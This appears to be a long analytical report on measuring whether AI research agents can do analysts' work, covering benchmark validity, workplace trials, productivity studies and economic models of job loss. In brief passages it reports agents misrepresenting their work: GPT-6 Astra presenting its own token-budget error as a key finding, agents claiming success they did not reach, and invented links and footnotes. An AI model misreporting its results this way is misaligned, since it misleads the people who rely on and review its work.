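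Ordinary software can check some things more cheaply than people or agents can, such as whether the totals add up and whether a quoted figure appears in the cited filing. Sometimes it can do the whole job. In a later round of their study, Theodoro and Theodoro found that the best agent setup cost 5,699 reais per company on clean documents, while a stronger set of fixed rules cost 108. But audit defects suit fixed rules unusually well. On FutureSearch's income question, a program could catch an invented link, but it would probably not notice that an agent had confused household income with personal income.

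There may be no safe way to skip human review for difficult questions. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests rules for deciding which answers to hard financial questions an organisation could release without it. Even with a confidence threshold of 0.95, more than 10% of the released answers were wrong. With an error tolerance of 5%, no rule qualified in any of 30 repetitions, even with 800 expert evaluations available. When no rule qualifies, the framework sends the questions to human experts.

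## Checking that the score measures analytical skill

Every estimate of the time an agent saves starts from a success rate in a test. An employer who uses these estimates assumes that an agent which wins or ties in 85% of GDPval's comparisons will do about as well on the firm's own reports. Designers of exams and hiring tests have had to justify such inferences for decades, and researchers have begun to apply their methods to AI.

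### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes criteria, which people can measure directly, from constructs, which they can't. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that it can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim concerns a criterion, and anyone with the book can test it. Expert reasoning is a construct that also includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test. The olympiad score is therefore fairly good evidence that the system can answer the textbook questions, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as an expert.

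For FutureSearch's tasks, how often an agent traces further statistics to their origin is a criterion, while analytical skill is a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a flawed benchmark can still be useful, because it may support a narrow claim even if it can't support a broad one.

For a benchmark of analysts' work, most of the literature on validity comes down to five checks.

| Check | Technical name | Data needed | What failure looks like |
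|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the work | content validity | a record of how analysts spend their hours | whole kinds of work have no tasks |
| Repeatability | reliability | several runs of each task and several graders for each answer | agents change places from one run or grader to the next |
| Agreement with other tests of the skill | convergent validity | many agents' scores on several research tests | agents that do well on one research test do badly on another |
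| Separation from other skills | discriminant validity | scores on those other skills, or the same analysis in different formats | a better layout raises the score |
| Prediction outside the test | predictive validity | results at work for agents with different scores | agents with higher scores are no more useful |

### What designers usually check

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers were generous about what counted. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, 32.4% included a human baseline, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

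At least 27% of the benchmarks relied to some extent on convenience sampling, or using whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model performs with larger numbers. Similarly, an agent's score on questions with published answers wouldn't predict how it performs on questions without them.

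These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024, before nearly all the benchmarks of analysts' work came out. FutureSearch's test from that year did better than most at using real tasks and studying the agents' errors, but it had only eight tasks and ran each agent once per task.

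### Coverage and repeatability

Coverage is hard to check, mainly because nobody has matched these benchmarks to a log of analysts' hours. It is easier to check whether the tasks require analytical skill at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Designers can catch this flaw by running such an agent themselves. Deep Research Bench's runs without web access served a similar purpose and showed that the claim-checking tasks were a poor test of research.

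Repeatability depends on both the agent and the grader. To measure the agent's repeatability, the designer needs to run each task several times. FutureSearch ran its own agents twice on each Deep Research Bench task, but its paper *A guide for LLM-assisted web research* reports only one run per task for each of 11 commercial research tools. A single run per task can show that a tool is far behind the others, but not which of two similar tools is better.

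For graders, the usual measure corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, their corrected agreement is (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system. By that standard, one expert's verdict on one report is unreliable. But averaging three experts' verdicts raises the reliability to about 0.68 by a standard formula, and an average over 220 tasks is more stable still. GDPval is therefore much better for comparing models than for judging a single report.

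Most designers don't give readers enough information to do this calculation. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate problems, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

Graders can also agree and be wrong, as any number of them could have done when applying the mistaken criterion in FutureSearch's income rubric.

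### Agreement and separation

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If the benchmarks measure what their designers intended, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. For most capabilities, this pattern did not appear. A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests or two knowledge tests did.

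Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), and found that a shared format predicted similar rankings of AI systems about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When they grouped tests only by whether a language model graded them, a shared subject no longer predicted more similar rankings.

One of their examples of how a test can measure the wrong skill is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. An analyst benchmark can have the same problem, since an agent that can't open a PDF may lose marks that were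 meant to measure judgement.

The study covered only questions with a single response, so it is indirect evidence about agents that search the web. It is still a reason to be careful when two benchmarks of research reports agree, because if a language model grades both, the agreement may come from biases the graders share. It would be better to compare a report benchmark with a test that has short factual answers. DRACO and Deep Research Bench are such a pair, and they rank Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 in opposite order.

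Comparing two or three models provides little evidence. Even with 11 models, the number in Deep Research Bench's first comparison of live and frozen runs, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.88. With 53 models, the interval narrows to between 0.39 and 0.75, but this is still too narrow because models from the same developer resemble each other.

Checking that a score measures analytical skill is hardest when the score combines several qualities. According to *Web$hell* (2026), DeepResearch Bench (not the FutureSearch benchmark with almost the same name) uses a language model to compare the agent's report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. An agent can therefore raise its overall score by writing more clearly. Wang and colleagues assess presentation, citation accuracy and depth separately in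 LiveResearchBench, so a reader can see which has improved.

*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) leaves less room for style to affect the score. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent compares eight companies or other entities on eight dimensions, and a language model grades each of the 64 cells against a reference answer. The rubric specifies when the agent should report that information is unavailable. This format suits comparisons of competitors, but it doesn't test whether the agent can choose which competitors and dimensions matter.

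Designers could test whether the score separates analysis from presentation by giving graders three versions of the same report: one plain, one well laid out, and one with a wrong market size. The layout should hardly change the score, and the wrong figure should clearly lower it. GDPval's experiment with a formatting prompt came close to this test, but the prompt also told the model to check its work.

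Outsiders can run few of these checks on the published averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that mismatched questions and hidden influences on scores are visible only in the results for each question. FutureSearch keeps most of its Deep Research Bench tasks private, but it could publish every agent's score on each numbered task without releasing the questions. Others could then run the statistical checks, though they couldn't read the questions for flaws.

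### What hiring tests predict

Employers have long had a human equivalent of an analyst benchmark in the work-sample test, where an applicant does a piece of the job, such as building a valuation model. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated the correlation between work-sample scores and later job performance at 0.54, the highest of the 19 hiring methods they compared. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.33.

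If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants is the better worker 68% of the time. With a correlation of 0.33, this falls to 61%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that many of the older estimates were too high because of a statistical correction. Employees vary less than applicants do, which lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance among employees, and researchers had corrected for this even in studies where the effect was small. But that can't explain why the estimate for work samples fell, because Schmidt and Hunter note that their data didn't allow the correction there. The lower figure probably reflects newer studies.

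The revision also supports tests that imitate real work. Methods specific to a job, such as work samples and tests of job knowledge, now rank above general measures such as intelligence tests, though the correlation for work samples is only 0.02 higher than for intelligence tests. Results vary between workplaces. By the revised estimates, the correlation for work samples would exceed 0.21 in about nine settings out of ten.

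Applying these correlations to agents would be a mistake. A work sample predicts performance partly because people who have the skills it tests tend to have others it doesn't test. An applicant who can build a sound valuation model has usually spent years in classrooms and offices, where she also learned to ask when a request is unclear and not to invent sources. Employers use work samples only with people who already know the job, so nearly all applicants share some of this background.

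A model can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another. In FutureSearch's 2024 test, o1-preview produced the best single result, on the income question, but also a list of mostly invented links, a combination that would be very surprising in a human applicant.

Developers also train models on tasks that resemble the tests, far more intensively than any applicant could practise. Epoch AI uses the word "benchmaxxing" for prioritising high scores over the abilities they are supposed to measure.

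Hiring tests also have an easier purpose, which is to help an employer choose the best applicant for a vacancy. A correlation between test scores and job performance is enough for that. An employer who is considering replacing an analyst needs to know whether the agent is good enough. Even if benchmark scores ranked agents perfectly by their usefulness at work, the ranking would not show which agents, if any, could do the job.

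### The case for expecting transfer

However, models' scores rise together across very different fields, which suggests that a good score reflects some general ability. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine scores from many benchmarks into a single index of capability. If the index measures a general ability, a model that improves on benchmark tasks should also improve on analytical work that no benchmark contains.

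Another explanation from Epoch AI is that companies may collect training data for every important field, so that all the scores rise at once without any common cause inside the model. In that case, improvement would be much less certain in work the companies had not trained their models for.

Some evidence suggests that models' skills do transfer to tasks they weren't trained on. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI hasn't disclosed and that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also rebuild large software packages nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure how far this transfer extends to work that is hard to verify, which includes much of what makes an analyst valuable.

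We can therefore reasonably expect a model with clearly higher scores to do better at most untested research too. The scores are weaker evidence of how a model behaves, such as whether it asks when unsure or admits that it found nothing. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on tests of refusal or bias often agreed only weakly with rankings on other tests of the same thing, so behaviour seems to vary more across tests than capability does.

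### Long tasks and matched short tasks

An analyst's project has many steps, and benchmark designers often score them separately and add up the marks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the sum can mislead. Suppose an agent has to make four independent repairs to a program, and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it does them one at a time. Its average mark is 80%, but its chance of completing all four is about 41% (0.8⁴).

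If the agent completes the whole job 41% of the time, the length of the task has added no special difficulty. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, something else is going wrong. Its earlier changes may have damaged the program, or it may have lost track of the goal. Peng and colleagues call the gap the horizon residual and measure it as

residual = ln(expected success / observed success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

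A residual of zero means that results on the short tasks correctly predicted the result on the long one. The residual can be negative, because an agent working on the whole task may notice and fix an early mistake.

This is a proposed test procedure, and Peng and colleagues found no study that carries it out in full. The closest evidence they cite is ChainSWE, a test of agents on 304 software bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Those earlier changes made later bugs harder to fix. The drop isn't merely due to longer chains having more places to fail, because both figures count individual bugs.

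In another study, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of software projects, but at most 38% when they worked continuously on the same code. This comparison is harder to interpret, since nobody has used the scores on separate stages to predict the score on a whole project.

Adding up scores on an analyst's subtasks is therefore reasonable only when a person checks each piece before the agent starts the next. For example, a firm can use separate success rates for collecting figures and fitting a curve if someone corrects the figures before the agent fits the curve. If the agent does the whole report alone, the firm needs the success rate for whole reports, which may be much lower than the average subtask score.

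FutureSearch's rubric can't provide the comparison, because it marks the separate steps and the final answer from the same run. To find the residual for the income question, FutureSearch would also have to start agents from correct intermediate results, for example by giving them the official mean and median and asking only for the curve. This is harder than in programming, where software can test each stage. An agent that started with the averages for each fifth of the population would also need a different next step.

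Combining results from different studies raises a similar difficulty. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that two well-supported findings don't always support a conclusion when combined. The first finding has to end with the same system, kind of work, conditions, outcome and period that the second starts from. His example is companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, based on how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

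The estimate that a professional using GPT-5.5 works about 2.2 times as fast is uncertain because it combines a success rate from GPT-5.5's drafts in 2026 with review times from experts who read older models' drafts in 2025. Better drafts might take less time to review, or more if their mistakes are harder to find. Timing reviewers on GPT-5.5's drafts would fix this mismatch. A firm could also measure the whole process on its own work, though, as Reynolds notes, such a study would replace the benchmark's evidence rather than extend it.

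### The checks applied to four benchmarks

The marks in this table are judgements. "Untested" means that the designers don't appear to have published suitable data.

| Check | FutureSearch's 2024 test | Deep Research Bench | Bench to the Future 3 | Finance Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of analysts' work | partly shown | partly shown | untested | partly shown |
| Repeatability | untested | partly shown | shown | partly shown |
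| Agreement with other tests | untested | untested | partly shown | untested |
| Separation from other skills | partly shown | partly shown | shown | partly shown |
| Prediction outside the test | untested | untested | partly shown | untested |

Bench to the Future 3 does best on the statistical checks. Scores depend on what actually happened, so graders can't disagree, and the large number of questions keeps the intervals narrow. FutureSearch reports an interval of 0.109 to 0.123 for its own system. Good writing doesn't raise a forecast's score, and there were five checks for leaked answers. FutureSearch also follows its agents on live leaderboards and real markets, which is closer to a result outside the test than anything the other three offer. But it has not shown how much of an analyst's time goes into forecasts of this kind.

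The other three benchmarks include more of the work analysts do, but there is less evidence that their scores measure skill at it. All three drew on clients or practitioners, so they get partial credit for coverage. They also get partial credit for separation because they grade mainly facts and steps, so style has less effect on the score. Finance Agent gets only partial credit for repeatability because Claude Opus 5.5's score changed by nine points between two versions.

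For these three, the most important missing evidence is whether scores predict performance on real work. To collect it, researchers would need to give the same real assignments to agents with different scores and record how much of each agent's work the analysts kept. A dozen agents would be too few for a precise answer. Studies of hiring tests typically followed 40 to 70 employees, and Schmidt and Hunter report that even with samples that large, chance was the largest source of disagreement between studies.

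## Trying agents on a workplace's own tasks

Short of replacing someone, the most direct way to get that evidence is to give an agent tasks an organisation already does and judge the results as if a member of staff had handed them in. This is slower and less tidy than a benchmark, but the tasks come with their real context, and the person who would have to use the work decides whether it is good enough.

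Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this is a good trade. Its writer, the researcher Anson Ho, points out that models matched GDPval's professionals soon after OpenAI released the test, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. He attributes this gap to the need for tests that researchers can run quickly and often, which limits the tests to clean, closed-ended tasks. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effects, since firms take time to change how they work. A workplace trial helps separate the two explanations, because if agents fail at a firm's own tasks, slow adoption isn't the only obstacle.

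### How to run a trial

A firm would begin by listing its analysts' recurring tasks and the hours each takes. Epoch AI has made a similar list of over sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Those ratings are opinions, which a trial can check.

The agent then gets what a new employee would get, such as the files, some past examples and access to the same software. The usual reviewer decides whether to use the work, correct it or have someone redo it, and records every correction and how long it took. When a new model comes out, the firm tests it on the same tasks.

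The hours spent on the tasks matter as much as the verdicts on the output. The figures below are invented, and the last column includes the time people spend checking and correcting the agents' work.

| Task | Weekly hours without the agent | Agent's rubric score | Weekly hours with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating charts | 4 | 95% | 1 |
| Collecting competitors' figures | 10 | 80% | 4 |
| Writing a market report | 14 | 65% | 12 |
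| Client calls and planning | 12 | not tried | 12 |
| Total | 40 | | 29 |

The agent averages 80% on the three tasks it tried but saves only 11 of the 40 hours, about 28%. It does worst on the task that takes longest, and nobody could assign it the calls.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

Ho deliberately chose three tasks that he thought would be hard for AI. People at Epoch AI had already done all three, and most came from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it. He counted an attempt as a success only if he would use the result, and none of the three tasks met that standard.

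| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | worked, but with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | main text copied to one site, footnotes made up | 10% | mid-2028 |

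Writing the article was the task closest to an analyst's work. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the results of a survey in which people had forecast AI progress. Claude's first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. It also attributed forecasters' underestimates of progress in cybersecurity to the field getting less public attention, but gave no evidence for this. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds, and Claude fixed some problems but introduced others.

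The publishing task usually takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text out of Google Docs. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, did better, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a garbled draft to more than ten thousand subscribers. A firm that runs such a trial should give the agent accounts that can't publish or make payments.

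Ho's forecasts for two of the tasks draw on METR's time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February the best models had a horizon of about six hours, and Ho expected it to double roughly twice a year. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. That would reduce a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 7.5 minutes, so a two-hour publishing task was four to five doublings away. At Ho's expected rate, agents would reach it sometime in 2028, which fits his date.

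Ho's 10% forecast for the web interface looks too low by the same method. He guessed that the task would take a person several days, and that the horizon would be about one day by December. But two doublings from six hours give 24 hours of work, which is three working days. The trend alone therefore suggests a higher chance, though he also required the copy to be as good as the published original. For the article, he had no trend to extrapolate and relied on intuition.

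If the three outcomes are independent, his probabilities imply a chance of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 77%, that agents would still fail all three tasks at the end of 2026. Another year of failure would therefore be weak evidence for or against his later dates.

Ho does not expect to lose his job as soon as agents can do these tasks, because he would move on to others. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude gets better at writing them, the difficult part becomes understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions on the spot. He thinks such shifts can continue for a surprisingly long time, and that people who reduce a job to one task will tend to predict its end too early.

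### Eleven tasks and a score of 65%

Epoch AI later ran a larger trial. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would have. It got one attempt per task, with no human help.

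Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items on which Epoch AI would judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that the task was fine to automate. None of the work reached that standard, and a reviewer would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

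The score also doesn't mean that agents could save 65% of the time, because they may have met the easier items. In the research tasks, for example, the models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who relied on the write-up alone would have been misled about the models, and could have discovered the error only by looking at the runs. A market analyst makes the same kind of mistake if her spreadsheet drops every company with a missing figure and she reports that the market is shrinking.

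Another of the group's trials had a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best reached 15% of the human method's gain. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An employer should therefore not rely on an agent's own account of its work in place of review.

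Agents did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work where they had to infer a standard from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch AI's style, but it crammed so much into one graphic that the graphic communicated little. A staff designer given the same task made a simple chart.

Hong and colleagues had also planned to include a basic chart-making task, but they removed it because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Chart-making is the clearest case of substitution in the trial, but the 65% average excludes it. If all tasks count equally, adding it back with a perfect score would raise the average only to about 68%, but the number of tasks that agents can do would rise from none of 11 to one of 12.

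Removing tasks that agents have mastered helps a benchmark distinguish between new models, but makes it worse at tracking replacement. If Epoch AI kept removing them, the average could stay near 65% for years while agents took over more of the work. A firm that runs its own trial should keep those tasks on the list, along with the hours each one takes.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, although the two in the title lead Epoch AI's general capability index. This is good evidence that a top general score isn't enough to meet this workplace's standard, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled, because a model can improve a great deal without reaching the standard on any task.

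The agents also worked under stricter conditions than a new employee, who could ask what a graphic was for, show a draft to a colleague and try again. The trial tests whether an agent can work entirely alone, but an employer might be satisfied with one that needs a single round of comments, as long as giving the comments takes less time than doing the task.

### What experiments with assisted workers show

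Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with professional analysts at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all involving the development and marketing of a new product, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. On a separate business problem that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants with AI were wrong more often than those without it.

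The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 could not carry out long research by itself. The tasks were also invented for the study rather than done for clients. But the experiment had a large sample and random assignment, which Epoch AI's trials lack, and it showed that the same tool can help or hinder the same kind of worker depending on the task.

More recent evidence comes largely from programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which randomly selected developers got an AI assistant that suggests code. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, in a total sample of 4,867. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

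*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most estimates of productivity gains from AI in software development, consulting, law, customer support and writing fall between 15% and 50%. Most of these estimates concern chatbots and code completion. The paper cites limited and mixed evidence on agents. One randomised trial found that agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, while other studies found gains of 35–40%.

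All these figures compare people with and without AI, so none of them measures what an agent can do on its own. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report alone and seven with an agent. In one firm, the agent might write the whole report and she might spend the seven hours checking it. In another, the agent might only find sources, and she would do everything else. Both firms would record a 30% saving in time, but the first is much closer to replacing her, because a more reliable agent would cut the hours of checking.

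To show which case applies, an experiment needs a third group in which agents work alone. The same reviewers also need to judge the reports from all three groups. Including the agent-only group can change the conclusion, as it did in Mercor's study of accountants.

### More code, but few more releases

A worker can also produce much more without giving her employer much more to sell. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer, an economist there, on reports that developers can do a day's work in minutes. Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to check how much of this extra output reaches users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

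The table gives the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 times |

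Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The study was not a randomised experiment, so the results would exaggerate the effect if developers tended to adopt a new tool just as they started a big project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to developers who adopted coding tools that don't use AI. Their sample also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use.

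They attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which is low enough that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

A single stage is enough to show how this works. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work that arrives and H the human effort spent on it, both relative to their old levels, and give the two equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity). An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

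output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. But if A is 2.8 and reviewers also put in 50% more effort, output rises by 80%. Human review limits what the firm can deliver, so additional review becomes very valuable.

Slow growth in output does not mean that people's jobs are safe, because a small rise in releases is compatible with a large saving of labour. Suppose that writing and reviewing each took half of all hours, that agents now do all the writing without using any human time, and that the firm wants no more output than before. By the same formula, reviewers could then work 21% fewer hours, and total human hours would fall by about 60%.

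The gap continues after release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

### Would analysis show the same gap?

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, but there are good reasons to expect a similar pattern in commissioned research. If a consultancy's agents draft 100 market reports a week instead of 20, and the partner who signs them has time to read only 20, the other 80 are worth little. The client also has to understand the report and decide what to do, and agents don't speed that up much.

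The kinds of work that agents do poorly make the gap more likely. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, graded models on 40 complete projects against rubrics and found that most recent models did well on structured tasks. In Epoch AI's trials, agents also did well on structured tasks but were weak at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. People would still have to do those parts, which would delay the rest of the work.

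On the other hand, a report often stands alone, whereas new code has to work with everything already in the product. A client who orders a report also doesn't have to find it among thousands of others. Some analysis is useful in bulk. For example, a firm that checks the finances of 50 suppliers every month could check 500, and someone would need to read only the few results that look worrying. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain many improvements.

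The gap is likely to be large for reports that lead to a single important decision, and smaller for routine monitoring. A firm can measure it by counting drafts, accepted reports and decisions that used a report, before and after introducing agents. If the firm counts only drafts, it will probably overestimate what the agents contribute.

### Small samples and unusual workplaces

These trials involve few tasks because each one takes so much work to set up and judge. If we count the chart task, agents met Epoch AI's standard on one task out of 12. The 12 weren't a random sample of the group's work, and Ho chose his three partly because they were hard. Even with a random sample of 12, the same result would mean that agents could meet the standard on as many as 34% of the group's tasks, at 95% confidence.

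A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a report may look for faults she would forgive in a colleague's work, or overlook faults because she is impressed. Ho, for example, knew which draft was Claude's. A firm can reduce this problem by mixing agents' reports with employees' and removing the names, though reviewers may still recognise the agent's style, as GDPval's graders did. The firm should also mark employees' first drafts against the same rubric to get a human baseline.

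Many of the people who run these trials have a stake in the result. Employees may be judging whether a machine can do their own jobs, and a manager who has just bought a tool wants it to work. Vendors who report success in their own offices, as OpenAI did with its finance team, have the strongest interest. Publishing the tasks and standards before running the agents would make it harder for organisations to report only the results they liked.

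Epoch AI is also an unusual workplace. Its staff study AI, so they probably notice an AI's mistakes sooner than most managers would. They publish much of their work, so newer models' training data may include it. They also expect work to be fit for publication, whereas a fund manager who needs a rough figure before a meeting might accept something that Epoch AI would reject.

The results also depend on how people use the agents. Ho thinks some programmers get much more out of AI than he does, and he spent at most an hour on each task. He suggests that economists, lawyers and others repeat the exercise with three of their own regular tasks. For analysts, the most informative versions would come from firms that sell research, because a client's decision to pay for a report is a better test than a colleague's opinion of it.

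## From tasks done to jobs lost

Suppose a research firm runs a trial like Epoch AI's and finds that agents cut its analysts' hours per report by 40%. Whether the firm then employs 40% fewer analysts depends on how demand for its reports responds and on what happens to the tasks left to people.

### The task-based model

Economists usually approach such questions with the task-based model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. As in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it. But it also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. The technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines. Total employment can therefore rise or fall.

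Some workers already report new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had no chatbot initiative said that chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with about 17% of those whose employers had one. Most users (85%) said they spent the time saved on other work. These answers fit the model, though they don't show whether the new tasks are worth a salary.

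### Cheaper reports and more of them

The effect of demand depends on its price elasticity, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If hours per report and the price both fall by 40%, then

total hours, relative to before = 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε)

| Elasticity | Reports sold, relative to before | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −40% |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | −23% |
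| 1 | 1.67 | none |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | +29% |

The calculation assumes that report quality, analysts' wages and the elasticity stay the same, and that the 40% saving is net of the time spent on review. It also assumes that competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to clients, and that labour is the only cost. These last two assumptions favour the analysts, because they make the price fall further and demand rise more. If offices, data subscriptions and other fixed costs make up 40% of the price, the price falls by only 24%. With an elasticity of 1, total hours then fall by 21%, and keeping them level would require an elasticity of about 1.9. If the firm doesn't cut its price, it sells no more reports and needs 40% fewer hours.

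Demand is probably more elastic for routine monitoring than for reports on a single decision, such as an acquisition. Clients may also run the agents themselves, which would reduce demand for outside analysts no matter how cheap their reports were.

### Jobs whose parts depend on one another

The effect of automation is easiest to predict when each task adds separately to the value of the product. An analyst's tasks rarely work like that, since a well-argued report with the wrong market size may be worthless. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others.

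In a simple example with invented numbers, a report has three parts: finding data, analysing them and advising the client. Its value is the product of the three parts' qualities. An analyst who spends a share h of her time on a part does it with quality √h, while an agent does any part with quality 0.9.

| Parts done by the agent | Quality of each of the analyst's parts | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
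| None | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| All three | – | 0.73 |

On a benchmark that tested each part separately, the agent would score 0.9 on every part and the analyst 0.58. But the best report comes from giving the agent all but one part, so that the analyst can spend all her time on that one.

Handing the first part to an agent adds 0.26 to the value, and handing over the second adds 0.36. If setting up an agent costs 0.28 per part, automating one part loses money, but automating two makes a profit. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so adoption can jump even when the technology improves smoothly.

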